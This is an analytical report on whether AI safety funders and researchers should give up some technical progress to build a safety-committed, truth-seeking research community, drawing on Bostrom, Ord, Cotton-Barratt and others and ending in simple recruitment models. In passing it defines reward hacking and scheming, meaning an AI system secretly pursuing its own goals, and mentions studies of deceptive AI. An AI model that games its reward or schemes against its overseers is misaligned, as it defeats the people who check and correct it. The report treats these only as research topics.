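# Whether to give up some technical progress in AI to build a research community committed to safety

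## What is being traded, and where the proposal came from

AI safety is the field of research and policy that tries to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. The history *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* dates the field's formal work to the 2000s, when writers such as Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom started to analyse AI systems with tools from decision theory, and online communities and research centres formed around the subject. The field was still tiny in 2014, when Bostrom, then director of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, published a book about superintelligence, meaning machines that would far outperform people at nearly every mental task.

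Most of *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) concerns what superintelligent machines might do and why they might be hard to control. In the last chapter, which turns to what people should do in the meantime, Bostrom suggested that it "could be worth foregoing some technical advances in the short term" if this filled the young field with people who care about safety and seek the truth, and who would probably attract others like themselves. He made the suggestion in one sentence, without quantifying the tradeoff or saying which advances he had in mind. Funders, research groups and individual researchers all face some version of this choice, with much more at stake than in 2014.

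### The reasoning in Bostrom's last chapter

Bostrom begins the chapter by arguing that a discovery is worth the benefit of having the answer sooner, which can be far less than the importance of the answer itself. If someone proves a famous theorem that others would have proved ten years later, the world gains ten years' use of the theorem. On this reasoning, much of philosophy and pure mathematics can wait, perhaps for minds better equipped than ours, but not the problems that people must solve before an intelligence explosion (a runaway improvement in machine intelligence).

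Urgency is only Bostrom's first criterion for choosing problems. Some technical problems have negative value, because solving them would speed up machine intelligence more than it would help us control it, and it is often hard to tell in advance which problems these are. Bostrom therefore prefers work that would help in a wide range of scenarios, using methods that a wide range of moral views would accept. He also wants problems to be "elastic", so that a little extra effort makes a visible difference. World peace is highly desirable but not elastic, because many people already work on it and a few more would make little difference.

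Two aims pass all of Bostrom's filters. One is strategic analysis, the search for ideas that could overturn one's view of which actions help and which harm. The other is capacity, a base of donors and researchers who take the long-term future seriously. Bostrom thinks early gains in both will compound, and he points out that a support base, unlike a finished technical result, can turn to new priorities as they emerge. He lists technical safety research a page later among the "particular measures" and warns that some work on controlling AI would also help make it more competent.

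Readers questioned the preference for robustly good actions early on. In a reply to *Superintelligence 29*, the closing post of an online reading group on the book, one reader compared it to ambiguity aversion, the habit of avoiding options merely because their odds are unclear. The same reader granted that the preference could make sense if people tend to overrate the benefits of their projects and underrate the harms, but noted that Bostrom had not argued this. The objection is fair, but it weakens the ranking only a little, because compounding and the ability to redirect people are valuable even to someone who counts only expected results. The ranking does depend on the claim that a little effort put into capacity achieves a lot, which was far easier to believe when almost nobody worked in the field.

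Bostrom's sentence about technical advances was aimed at early funders. It follows a remark that they may get to shape a field's culture "before the usual venal interests take up position and entrench". He was giving advice for a field's opening stage, and he assumed what is now often called a founder effect, the lasting influence of a field's first members on whom it attracts and how it works.

Bostrom's next paragraph explains why he asked for two qualities. He imagines a project that has spent years and millions of dollars on a prototype that is finally starting to work. Then someone finds a reason to think that a very different approach would be a bit safer. Bostrom would much prefer a developer that reliably scraps its own design then, though he concedes that it is not easy to build institutions that would do so on uncertain, speculative grounds. Such a project needs people who are safety-committed,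 meaning willing to give up pay, status or results when safety requires it. Otherwise they might see the flaw and carry on regardless. They also need to be truth-seeking, meaning disposed to look for errors in their own views and to change course when evidence or argument warrants it. Without that disposition, even safety-committed people might sincerely defend the unsafe design.

### The kinds of work involved

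Safety research is work whose purpose is to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, including harm from goals their makers did not intend. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces much of its technical agenda to a paper on five "concrete problems". They include reward hacking, where a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted, and scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems whose work people cannot fully check. Published research is more concentrated than that list suggests. *Whose Safety?* (2026) examined 2,182 safety papers from 2020 to 2025 and placed 72% of them in three areas:

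- interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model (34.9%)
- red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its failures (19.3%)
- alignment training, which teaches a model to behave as intended (18.2%)

The catastrophic risks that make up the field's public case hardly appear in these papers.

Capability research is work whose purpose is to make AI systems able to do more. This definition and the one for safety research are based on purpose, but the purpose of work doesn't reliably predict its effect. For example, a training method developed for safety that makes a model follow instructions more faithfully also makes the model more useful to its owner. This report therefore uses a third term, capability-relevant work, for any technical work, including safety research, that helps others build more capable AI.

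Field-building, which funders also call capacity-building, means recruiting, training and connecting people for a field. Examples in *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, include teaching an online course, matching newcomers with mentors, running fellowships or university groups, providing shared offices and making grants. Direct work, by contrast, means doing the research or policy work oneself.

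How much field-building can achieve depends on the horizon, the years left in which a new researcher's work can still affect how advanced AI turns out. If a recruit needs three years of training and the horizon is two, the training ends too late. In 2014 the horizon looked long. The expert surveys that Bostrom combined gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2040, and he thought the experts gave too little weight to later dates. Bostrom's website now describes the birth of superintelligence as "presumably not very far off".

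### Three trades

"Technical advances" in Bostrom's sentence could mean advances in safety or in AI. *Superintelligence 29* summarises the passage as advice about the culture of "the field of AI risk", in which case the lost advances would mostly be safety results. But Bostrom's next paragraph is about the AI field as a whole and its leading projects, where the lost advances would be in AI itself. At least three different trades fit his sentence, and people can accept one while rejecting another.

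In one version of the trade, a safety researcher spends time on field-building instead of research. For example, someone who studies the inner workings of language models gives up a year of papers to run a fellowship for newcomers, and the field loses whatever that person would have found out. 80,000 Hours favours this trade for many people, including some who would do well in research, and reports having seen many leave promising research or policy careers and do more good as field-builders. 80,000 Hours does field-building itself, and its judgement draws on a form of the multiplier argument, which holds that bringing other people into the field can do more than one's own direct work. In its version, someone who helps ten people into valuable roles can take credit for a fraction of each one's impact, and the fractions could add up to more than direct work would have achieved, depending on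 what the ten would have done otherwise. Most people choose research instead. The Pathfinder Fellowship helps its participants build university safety groups, but most of them have so far gone on to seek research jobs, according to 80,000 Hours.

A person or paper can sometimes contribute to both technical progress and community building. A professor can publish and train dozens of students. *Math for AI safety* (2026) sets out open problems for mathematicians and directs them to mentoring programmes, institutes and funders, so it serves as both a research agenda and a recruiting pitch.

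**Turning away able applicants.** A group refuses skilled people who lack a commitment to safety or a truth-seeking disposition, and so grows and produces more slowly. For example, a laboratory with ten vacancies and ten strong candidates hires only four, because the other six seem to want mainly the salary and prestige. This trade is the closest to what Bostrom said about filling the ranks. Whether it is worth making depends on two things he left open: whether anyone can detect these qualities in an interview, and where the rejected candidates go next. If the six join a less careful competitor, that also counts against the trade. Selection can also put off the people a group most wants. 80,000 Hours warns that the most capable newcomers may be the easiest to discourage, since they tend to have high standards and good alternatives.

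**Holding back capability-relevant work.** A group defers technical work that would help others build more capable AI, or does the work and withholds it. For example, a company finds a much cheaper way to train models and leaves it unused and unpublished for a year. Elsewhere in the book, Bostrom makes a related proposal to slow the development of dangerous technologies and speed up that of protective ones. But his sentence in the last chapter is about giving up advances *in order to* gain people. Holding back work fits that description only if it helps with recruitment, perhaps by attracting safety-committed researchers while failing to interest others. If it doesn't help, holding back may still be wise for other reasons.

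Holding back one's own work also differs from slowing AI everywhere. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a plan to slow AI everywhere from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit. The plan would delay superintelligence to 2040 by slowing research, forcing AI companies to be more transparent, and spreading power across more companies and countries. Rivals would slow down too under such a plan. A group that holds back alone is the only one to give up progress, and others may do the same work a few months later.

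These trades can conflict. A course that takes in thousands of students is a worthwhile trade for a researcher who wants to multiply his or her efforts, but it makes a field's early membership harder to keep small and carefully chosen.

### What has changed since 2014

In 2014 the field had few people and got little attention, and most AI developers ignored it. A few years later Bostrom told Ford, in *Architects of Intelligence*, that the field had far more talent and money and that DeepMind and OpenAI had their own safety researchers. He also told Fitch, in *Letter from Utopia*, that the task was now to recruit "some really bright researchers" rather than to raise concern, and that ideally the safety and AI-development communities would become one. Frontier companies, which train the most capable models, now employ many safety researchers, and 80,000 Hours estimated that the field had over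 a thousand full-time people by 2025. One of Reed's interviewees thinks that alignment researchers inside these companies face diminishing returns. AI systems also do a growing share of AI research. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), computation already produces more results per dollar than a junior researcher does. On budget grounds alone, that would be a reason to train fewer people, but the paper recommends investing in more people who understand a field, to audit and steer what the machines produce. It acknowledges that nobody can yet say exactly what their role will be.

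If AI agents can do much of the research, a researcher who spends a year away from the laboratory gives up less technical progress. A recruit who would only have added more results is also less valuable, so the case for field-building then depends on recruits' judgement and integrity, the qualities Bostrom named.

Bostrom's own recent work complicates the timing. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) models when to launch such a system if only the interests of people now alive count. In many settings, the best course is to move quickly to human-level AI and then pause briefly before full deployment. His 2014 discussion mostly took future generations into account as well, and from that standpoint he saw strong reasons for a later arrival; he has left a new analysis of it for another paper. Much of the 2026 result depends on his assumption that safety research will advance fastest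 once researchers have the actual system to study, with a burst lasting weeks to months and then about a year of slower but still fast progress. If he is right, safety results from before that period count for less than they seem to, and a great deal depends on who is in place when it begins. Bostrom adds that the value of safety tests then depends on whether decision-makers will let the results change their plans, which is the same problem as with the half-finished prototype, but with much less time.

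### The available evidence

No published study appears to have tested Bostrom's proposal directly. A proper test would compare several young fields, some of which had recruited for commitment and truth-seeking and others for early results, and would follow them for a decade or more. AI safety has had only one history. The evidence that does exist is indirect:

- arguments about founder effects and multipliers
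- formal models of when to recruit and when to do research
- estimates of how far safety work speeds up capabilities
- histories of organisations that put people or principles first
- head counts and career records
- surveys, interviews and observation of the field
- field experiments on hiring, which are better at isolating causes but come from outside AI

Some existing work gives reason for caution about choosing people for their outlook. People in the field interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) commonly listed insularity and too little independent thought among the safety movement's mistakes, though the sample partly reflected who was easy to reach and was not necessarily representative. For a 2024 ethnography, Ahmed and colleagues observed the community's forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*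 (2026), they found close-knit networks and shared jargon that gave the community influence, along with a risk that its members would come to think alike. A field that recruits for truth-seeking could end up with people who merely agree with each other, and its members may find it hard to tell the difference.

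## The arguments for choosing people over early results

Three arguments support Bostrom's trade: that founders shape a field for a long time, that people can change direction when a plan fails, and that recruiting someone can achieve more than doing the work oneself. But they support different policies. The influence of founders is a reason to keep a young field small and selective, while the return on recruiting is a reason to grow it quickly.

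### Founder effects

Bostrom only hinted at this argument. Spelled out, it runs roughly as follows:

- People who join a field early attract others like themselves.
- They also set its norms, such as how readily people admit mistakes, and later arrivals pick these up.
- Once the field offers money and prestige, it draws people who care less about safety, and its norms become much harder to change.
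- So a field that holds out for safety-committed, truth-seeking people at the start will have more of them when it matters, which is worth some early results.

The conclusion depends on the founders' influence lasting, and that influence could fade quickly. If a field starts with ten people, nine of them committed to safety, and each newcomer takes after a random existing member, the committed share stays at 90% on average, however large the field gets. But if a tenth of newcomers come for the salary instead, and only one in ten of those is committed, the share falls to about 60% by the time the field has a thousand members. If half of all newcomers come for the salary, it falls to about 18%. (The difference between the committed share of the field and that of the people who come for the salary shrinks roughly as n^(−e), where n is the size of the field and e is the fraction of newcomers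 who come for the salary.) Founders who want their outlook to last therefore need either some control over admission or a culture strong enough to change the people who come in.

The founders' ideas have lasted. Ahmed and colleagues argue in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* that the community's recruiting and its research reinforce each other, and that it stays influential because its members have spread through the tech industry, universities and policy organisations. Asya Bergal, who works on field-building grants at the funder Coefficient Giving, collected several career histories that fit this account in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026). In one, someone handed Marius Hobbhahn a copy of *Superintelligence* in his first week at university in 2015. He now runs Apollo Research, a nonprofit he founded to test AI systems for deceptive behaviour.

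Commitment may not spread as well as ideas do. Someone can learn all the founders' concepts and then take a job that rewards ignoring them. A commenter on Bergal's post thinks that some field-building is predictably very good and some predictably very bad, and suggests looking at whether the recruits end up in jobs that reward building more powerful AI or gaining personal power, or in jobs that reward helping people understand the situation accurately. If the commenter is right, an employer's incentives can undo a good founding culture within a few years.

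This argument has become more outdated than the others since 2014, because the founding period of AI safety as a whole is over. It still applies to new organisations and subfields, which are small enough for a few early hires to matter.

### Flexibility and timing

Bostrom points out that people can turn to new priorities. This flexibility matters most while nobody can be sure which safety problems will turn out to be important, so during that time, the argument goes, a field should prefer people to results.

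The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), worked out what this means for the order of the work. (An existential risk threatens human extinction or some comparably permanent loss.) He calls the problem nearsightedness. Someone who spends a decade making self-improving AI safer might learn afterwards that a different risk was more serious, that a different part of the problem was critical, that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway, or that regulation would have helped more. In any of these cases, she would have done better to wait until she could see the threat more clearly.

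Waiting is a reason to postpone direct work, but Ord describes other kinds of labour that gain from an early start:

- Course-setting means finding out whether a field is heading in the wrong direction and turning it round. The earlier the turn, the less effort goes to waste.
- Self-improvement means gaining abilities that last and cost little to maintain, such as a degree or a better-run organisation.
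- Growth means using labour now to get more labour later, by investing money or by persuading others to join. Ord thought an early hour of movement building could well yield a hundred hours of later work, though growth slows once the most easily interested people have joined.

Ord found it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later, and that labour spent on growth or direction could produce ten times as much value. Both figures are order-of-magnitude guesses. He also gave a reason to start some research early. When each stage must wait for the one before, as with the storeys of a skyscraper, adding more people at the end doesn't help much. He calls this factor serial depth. He was least certain about it, and the business examples he knew of suggested a head start of only a couple of years.

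Much of his case depended on the danger being far off. In 2014 he expected most of the risk from AI to arrive in 25 to 35 years. *Broad Timelines*, his March 2026 essay for the research group Forethought, gives a median date of 2038 for transformative AI, with an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years. He uses the term to mean AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that doubles the rate of scientific progress. In August he told Wiblin that his median was still 2038, but that he couldn't rule out transformative AI arriving in the next nine months.

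Even with those dates, Ord thinks slow projects such as founding a research field and training promising students can be very valuable. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so a project that takes five years keeps about 80% of the value it would have had with unlimited time. His example is AI governance. He hadn't heard of the field when he met Allan Dafoe, who was trying to found it, about ten years ago, and it now has hundreds of practitioners. But *Broad Timelines* also gives a reason to do direct work now. Safety and governance are probably more neglected today than they will be later, so an extra researcher adds more today, and in some cases this matters more than the risk that slow work arrives too late. *Broad Timelines* makes a much weaker case for postponing research than the 2014 essay did.

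Trained people are also less flexible than the argument assumes. Someone with eight years of experience in one method is in some ways as fixed as a finished result. Ord himself worried in 2014 that his community might be training specialists in one risk when it should have been building up more general-purpose labour. Money is easier to redirect, because funders can move grants without retraining anyone. Coefficient Giving's *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017) describes a small group of funders of the American conservative legal movement who criticised their own joint strategy, changed course and succeeded as a result.

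Researchers need to be willing as well as able to change direction. A brilliant researcher who can't admit that a research programme has failed is no easier to redirect than a published paper. Early results can also be more useful for changing direction than the argument implies. Ord accepts that a field may need some early research to learn whether a risk is credible and which parts of it to work on.

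### The multiplier argument

Bergal compares spending a little time on direct work with spending it on persuading an equally talented friend to do direct work for the rest of their life. If the friend agrees, the recruiter's lifetime impact nearly doubles, and the persuading takes up a small part of the recruiter's career.

She says this depends on two premises, one about how good the forgone direct work would have been and the other about how easy it is to persuade people as able as oneself. Most of her post is evidence for the second, drawn from career histories and from surveys her team ran in 2020 and 2023 of people working in the field or likely to enter it. She concludes that programmes and events reliably change what people do with their careers, even when they aren't exceptionally good.

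Bergal offers much less support for the premise about forgone work. She writes that she has no rigorous way to compare direct work with field-building, and offers her own and some colleagues' intuitions instead. In 2021, when she divided her time between grants for technical safety research and grants for field-building, she thought the field-building team had several times more impact, maybe ten times. She now thinks the opportunities in technical research are significantly better than they were then, but still believes that many of the people safety organisations are hiring for research and policy would do more good by founding field-building organisations or joining them early. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, a technical safety research nonprofit, told her he didn't know how many of them were capable of this, but that those who were should strongly consider it.

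For the comparison to hold, the friend must also not already be doing something about as valuable, or be about to join anyway. One commenter on the post objected that people with long experience in public health or in feeding the homeless seem to feel pressure to switch to AI whether or not it suits them. Another replied that the field needs many kinds of skill, and knew of two doctors with public health backgrounds who now do exceptional work on AI risk. But even if people turn out to be good at the new work, the value of the work they left still has to be subtracted from the gain.

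The other hidden premise is that the friend's work will do good, since a multiplier increases harm as well as benefit. One commenter argued that if field-building is credited with the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, its record so far is probably strongly negative. Bergal answered that anyone who counts those companies against field-building must also count the whole movement concerned with catastrophic AI risk in its favour, and that without the movement the world would face the same dangers with less understanding. She added that AI now attracts so much money and interest from elsewhere that future recruits will speed it up much less than earlier ones may have done. That last point seems sound, but whether field-building did more good than harm in its early years depends on how much sooner AI arrived because of those companies, which the exchange doesn't settle.

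The multiplier argument also has a limit. If persuading a friend to do the research were always better than doing it yourself, the friend should persuade someone else instead, and so on, and nobody would ever do the research. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who in 2015 modelled movement growth in terms of people's awareness of a movement and their inclination towards it, thought it obvious that movement building cannot always be better than direct work. The argument can only be about how to divide effort between the two, and it doesn't supply the numbers needed to find the right division.

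This argument also gives little reason to prefer people committed to safety. It depends on having equally able friends who stay for a whole career, so commitment matters mainly because it makes people less likely to leave. On its own, the argument favours a large course open to anyone over the small, careful recruitment that the founder argument supports.

The people who make the argument usually build fields professionally, so they have a stake in it. *AI safety undervalues founders* makes a similar case about people who start organisations. It discloses that its author is one of them and that many of its claims have less support than he would like. Bergal's employer gave away over $150 million through her team in 2025. Shlegeris's positive view therefore carries more weight, because his organisation, Redwood, took the other path. He compared Redwood with MATS, a programme that pairs early-career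 researchers with mentors, as two philosophies for getting more technical safety research done. He said it was very unclear which was better, and that a rule of thumb that would have discouraged people from working on MATS in its early days had turned out badly wrong.

### Research that recruits

Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, agrees with Bergal that there is too little field-building, but he regards it as complementary to direct work and wants researchers to spend more of their time on it. One reason the two are complementary is that recruitment depends on existing research for people to join, as Neel Nanda's career illustrates. Nanda, who now does research at Google DeepMind, had read about AI safety since he was 14 and spent time with an effective altruism group at Cambridge, but he still found the subject "kind of weird and vague" and expected to go into finance. A careers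 call put him in touch with people doing the work. After a year of internships he took a job at Anthropic, where he found a mentor, Chris Olah, and a kind of research that suited him.

Cryonics (freezing bodies in the hope of reviving them later) and molecular nanotechnology (the proposed construction of machines atom by atom) show what can happen when a young field puts outreach first. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) found that advocates in both fields came into conflict with scientists in neighbouring fields, which plausibly stunted growth. This seems to have happened partly because the advocates went to the public before they had done much technical work, and partly because they disparaged the neighbouring scientists. With only two cases and two causes, it is hard to say how much the lack of early technical results mattered.

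Ord anticipated much of this, accepting that early research could win academic credibility and that a movement would struggle to survive if its subject stayed abstract for too long. But he pointed out that these are reasons to do research *for the sake of* growth and direction, so they don't change his ordering. I think this is a good reply to the claim that research must come first, but not to the weaker claim that a field needs some of both.

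Early results do recruit researchers, but fashionable results attract people who follow fashions, and those are the people Bostrom hoped to get ahead of. Interpretability has drawn crowds of newcomers, and in a 2024 paper Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe gave an unflattering explanation: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* (2025), which quotes them, also reports complaints that the newcomers reinvent methods that language researchers already had.

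### Recognising commitment

In the early years, the field's low standing screened out many people who weren't committed to safety. Most academics thought of it as "very fringe", David Krueger of the University of Montreal told Transformer, and Saphra compared their suspicion to what people feel towards someone recruiting for a religion. Joining hurt people's reputations somewhat and brought them little money, so hardly anyone had a reason to pretend to care about safety. Now Saphra calls safety a "super, super hot topic", and applications to MATS have risen about twentyfold in three years. An applicant who mainly wants a well-paid job at a famous company now has a strong reason to claim to be concerned about safety, and can learn to talk about it fluently with a few weeks of reading.

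A group could test sincerity by asking for a sacrifice that insincere people won't make, such as a large pay cut, but this would also turn away sincere people who can't afford it. Hobbhahn told Bergal that he had really wanted to work on AI safety but kept wondering whether it was financially responsible, and that personal grants removed the worry. Such a test might have excluded him. Past conduct, such as leaving a good job over safety or publicly withdrawing a favourite result, is better evidence than interview answers, but few people in their early twenties have had the chance to show it.

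That leaves personal acquaintance, which takes little effort and is fairly reliable. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who recently vetted applicants for his own team, told Transformer that it is much easier to take on someone he already knows than to check a stranger from the internet. If everyone in the field chooses people this way, they will be hard to fool, but the field will consist largely of friends.

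Committed people also need skill. Someone who can't follow the technical argument won't find the flaw in Bostrom's half-finished prototype, however willing they are to scrap it. The skill required is rising, too. One commenter on Bergal's post guessed that perhaps half of the people who take up AI safety in the next year will never catch up with the best AI systems at research. Another replied that most of the field's impact comes from helping people understand what is at stake, and very little from research. Bergal has often seen newcomers do useful work in under a year. These replies are stronger for policy and communication than for technical work, where slow learners now compete with AI systems.

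Still, the objection about skill applies only to a laboratory that lowers its technical standards to fill vacancies. Bostrom didn't propose hiring for commitment instead of ability.

### Insularity and dilution

People who share aims work together quickly but also tend to share blind spots. The publication Transformer describes a field where a few donors pay for much of the research and training, and where researchers, funders and company staff are often friends, housemates or couples who work in the same handful of buildings. (Transformer's own main funder is Coefficient Giving, one of those donors.) When the same people hand out money, jobs and praise, agreeing with them is safest, and newcomers may defer to them without noticing. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has blamed the enthusiasm for one branch of interpretability on the sentiments of Anthropic's leadership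 and associated grantmakers.

Outside criticism could correct such errors, but much of the field doesn't seek it. When Krueger asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual machine-learning venues, they tended to say that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write such papers, and that they were too busy and nobody wanted to.

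The defence of a closed research circle is that outside review is slow. Even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and Hobbhahn told Transformer that three months at the frontier is like three years elsewhere. Peer review in computer science is also poor, with overworked reviewers passing papers to ChatGPT. Both points are fair, but a group can avoid these problems without closing itself off. It can hire only safety-committed people and still send its drafts to a sceptical outsider, who may well answer within a week. Much of the insularity that Transformer describes comes from shared money, housing and forums, and a field could loosen those ties without hiring anyone less committed.

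Dilution is the opposite danger. Ord, though enthusiastic about growth, warned that growing too fast could change a movement's core values or make it more likely to collapse. The EA Forum's *Value of movement growth* describes how many newcomers with their own priorities might slowly shift the whole movement towards them. The pace of growth greatly affects how well newcomers can learn from existing members. If nobody leaves, half the members of a group that doubles every year are always in their first year, compared with one in six in a group that grows by 20% a year.

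But if the field grows slowly, it loses the work that the people who didn't join would have done. A change in priorities is a loss only if the old priorities were better, and members who keep newcomers out because they assume they were have stopped looking for errors in their own views. The same outsider can make the field less insular or dilute it, depending on whether the field was right before they arrived.

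### When commitment discourages doubt

In Bostrom's prototype example, commitment and truth-seeking seem to go together. The new evidence is that the design is less safe than it could be, so the people who care most about safety have the most reason to accept it. Evidence that a danger is smaller than they thought, or that their favourite line of safety research achieves nothing, would be a harder test. Someone who has turned down a career in finance to work on that danger would rather not hear such evidence, and would find it less welcome the more they had given up.

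This may already affect research. Transformer quotes researchers who compare studies of scheming (an AI system secretly pursuing its own goals) with the ape-language studies of fifty years ago. They suspect that people concerned about powerful AI tend to over-interpret signs of rogue behaviour, especially when a small, close-knit group writes most of the papers. They want stricter standards of evidence because they take the risk seriously.

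The reading group on Bostrom's book ran into the same difficulty in 2015. *Superintelligence 29* quoted Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, who said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars, because there was no productive way to do it yet. A field that admits only people who already feel the danger would have excluded him. One participant found his position somewhat reasonable for technical work, and suggested stating in advance what would make the work worth starting, such as an AI system passing a particular test. Another said that the ideas most likely to overturn a plan are the ones that contradict what its supporters feel surest of, and wondered how anyone could seek them out without taking every crackpot seriously.

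The conflict eases if people commit to an outcome. Someone who wants AI to go well can doubt any particular danger, method or organisation, and can even conclude that their own job is pointless, without giving up the aim. Those doubts are harder for someone committed to the belief that a particular danger is real, or to the group that holds that belief. It is hard to tell these two people apart in an interview. The candidate who questions whether the risk is overstated may even seem the less committed of the two, so a group that screens for commitment can end up turning away the truth-seekers it also wants.

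## Models of recruiting now against researching now

A year of recruiting beats a year of research only if the recruits get enough done in the time left. That depends on how many people join who would not have joined anyway, how good they are, how long they stay and how much time is left. Nobody knows these numbers well enough for a formula to settle the question, but a formula does show which of them matter most. It also supports selective recruiting less than one would expect from the founder argument.

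### A small worked model

This model is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. A researcher gives up one year of research in order to recruit, and the year yields r recruits who would not otherwise have entered the field. They start work after one year. Each of them then produces q researcher-years of useful work a year, and stays from one year to the next with probability s, until the horizon ends after T years. The field loses 1 researcher-year and gains

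r × q × (1 + s + s² + ... + s^(T−2))

The bracket has T−1 terms because the recruits do nothing useful in the first year.

Suppose a large course takes almost everyone who applies. It takes two years of a researcher's time to produce one recruit (r = 0.5), the recruits are a bit less productive than the researcher (q = 0.8), and a tenth of them leave each year (s = 0.9). A selective programme finds fewer people (r = 0.3), but they are as good as the researcher (q = 1) and only 3% leave each year (s = 0.97). The gains, in researcher-years, are:

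| Horizon T | Open recruiting | Selective recruiting |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| 4 years | 1.08 | 0.87 |
| 5 years | 1.38 | 1.15 |
| 10 years | 2.45 | 2.40 |
| 11 years | 2.61 | 2.63 |
| 20 years | 3.46 | 4.39 |

Open recruiting makes up for the lost year if the horizon is at least four years, and selective recruiting does if it is at least five. Selective recruits are better and far more loyal. In the fifth year, 91% of them are still at work, against 73% of open recruits. But selective recruiting starts with 0.3 researcher-years of work a year, against 0.4 for open recruiting, so it takes about eleven years to move ahead.

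So anyone who favours selective recruiting on a shorter horizon needs another reason. Bostrom's was that the right people attract others like themselves. Suppose every recruit in either programme brings in one more person of the same kind every ten years, without spending time on it. Both programmes then do better, but selective recruiting still takes eleven years to catch up. If only recruits in the selective programme attract others, it catches up in six. Bostrom's argument therefore helps only if committed people attract more newcomers, or better ones, than other recruits do.

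Another possible reason is the harm that the wrong recruits do. Over a five-year horizon, open recruiting leads by 0.23 researcher-years, and its recruits contribute about 1.7 years of work. The lead disappears if one in fifteen of them does twice as much harm as a good researcher does good, for instance by speeding up AI capabilities. That assumption is plausible, though not obviously true.

### An uncertain horizon

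Nobody knows T in advance. A simple way to allow for this is to suppose that each year there is a fixed chance h that the horizon ends. The expected gain from a year of recruiting is then

r × q × (1 − h) / (1 − s × (1 − h))

When h is 20%, open recruiting yields 1.14 researcher-years and selective recruiting yields 1.07. At 15%, they tie at about 1.45. At 5%, roughly what Toby Ord's forecasts imply, selective recruiting yields 3.63 and open recruiting 2.62.

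At a rate of 15%, the two strategies tie, even though the horizon will more likely than not end within five years and the table shows selective recruiting losing clearly at five years. They tie because the horizon could also last fifteen or twenty years, and loyal recruits produce enough more in those cases to make up for the rest. Someone unsure about timelines therefore has more reason to be selective than someone certain of the same median date.

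Under the same formula, recruiting beats research when (r × q + s) × (1 − h) is greater than 1. With the numbers above, that holds when h is below about 23% for open recruiting and about 21% for selective recruiting.

People probably disagree mostly about r. Someone who talks an equally able friend into the field with a month's effort has an r of 12, and recruiting is then better on any horizon of two years or more. Someone who counts all the conversations that came to nothing, and leaves out the friends who would have joined anyway, might get 0.2. This range is so wide that estimating q or s carefully is hardly worthwhile until somebody has a better estimate of r.

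The comparison also slightly undervalues a year of research, because it counts only the research itself. *Patient vs urgent longtermism* points out that most of what people concerned with the long-term future "spend" today is investment, since it goes to research, career development and community-building that they hope will bring in more resources later. If a year of research also attracts a tenth of an open recruit, the net gain from recruiting falls by a fifth, and open recruiting takes five years to break even instead of four.

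### Bringing growth forward

The small model covers a single batch of recruits. In *How valuable is movement growth?*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) looks at the whole movement and asks how much sooner it will reach its final size if a few people join today.

He starts with a curve of membership against time that rises and then levels off. If an intervention shifts the entire curve earlier by some period, the extra work done is the area between the old curve and the new one, and for a small shift this area is

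(eventual size − current size) × period gained

Suppose a movement has 10,000 members, gains 10 a day and will level off at 100,000. Ten extra members put it one day ahead of schedule. That day is worth a day's work from the 90,000 people still to come, or about 250 years of one person's work, so each extra member is worth about 25 years of work. Cotton-Barratt warns that it is a coincidence that this figure is close to a plausible career length. An extra member is worth only 2.5 years if the movement will level off at 20,000, and 2,500 years if it will reach 10 million.

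Nearly all of that value comes from future members. If only work done before some date counts, they have to join before then, and the formula should use the movement's size on that date instead of its eventual size. With a five-year horizon and steady growth of 10 people a day, an extra member is worth five years of work, which is just their own. If the movement instead keeps growing at its initial percentage rate, about 37% a year, an extra member is worth about 14 years. Recruiting still looks good in either case if bringing in one member takes much less than five years of someone's time. But the much larger estimates depend on the movement becoming huge and having decades to grow.

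The calculation also depends on existing members causing the growth. Cotton-Barratt says that if something outside the movement drives growth, such as a new technology, an extra member today may matter much less in the long run. This is a problem for AI safety because 80,000 Hours attributes some of the field's growth to the surge of interest in AI after advanced language models appeared, though it doubts that the field would have grown nearly as much without active field-building. People whom ChatGPT made anxious would have joined anyway, so recruiters didn't cause them to join sooner.

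Cotton-Barratt tried the method on effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. He supposed that it had 3,000 members, each doing $5,000 worth of direct work a year, and that it might eventually do $10 billion worth a year on average. He cut the time gained per recruit by three-quarters, because an intervention usually helps with only some of the many steps in getting people to join. After further reductions he arrived at $300,000 of direct work per recruit. He admitted that the numbers were basically guesses, but said he would be mildly surprised if they were wrong by much more than a factor of ten. A reader who had commented on a draft replied that an error that large would not surprise him, and was sceptical that the movement would get very large. The doubt about size matters most, because Cotton-Barratt's median guess for the movement's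 eventual work was only $3 billion a year, and the average of $10 billion comes mainly from a small chance of enormous growth.

#### Quality and speed

Cotton-Barratt's model also shows how careless growth can reduce the total work a movement does. He distinguishes publicity, which makes more people aware of a movement, from advocacy, which improves their opinion of it. Suppose a publicity stunt brings a movement of 10,000 people another 300 members, a month's growth, but permanently puts off 1% of those who might have joined. At the movement's current size, that 1% is only 100 people, so the stunt produces a net gain at first. But if the movement would otherwise have grown to a million, it ends up 10,000 people short. Counting twenty years from when growth stops, the stunt destroys more than twice as much work as it creates.

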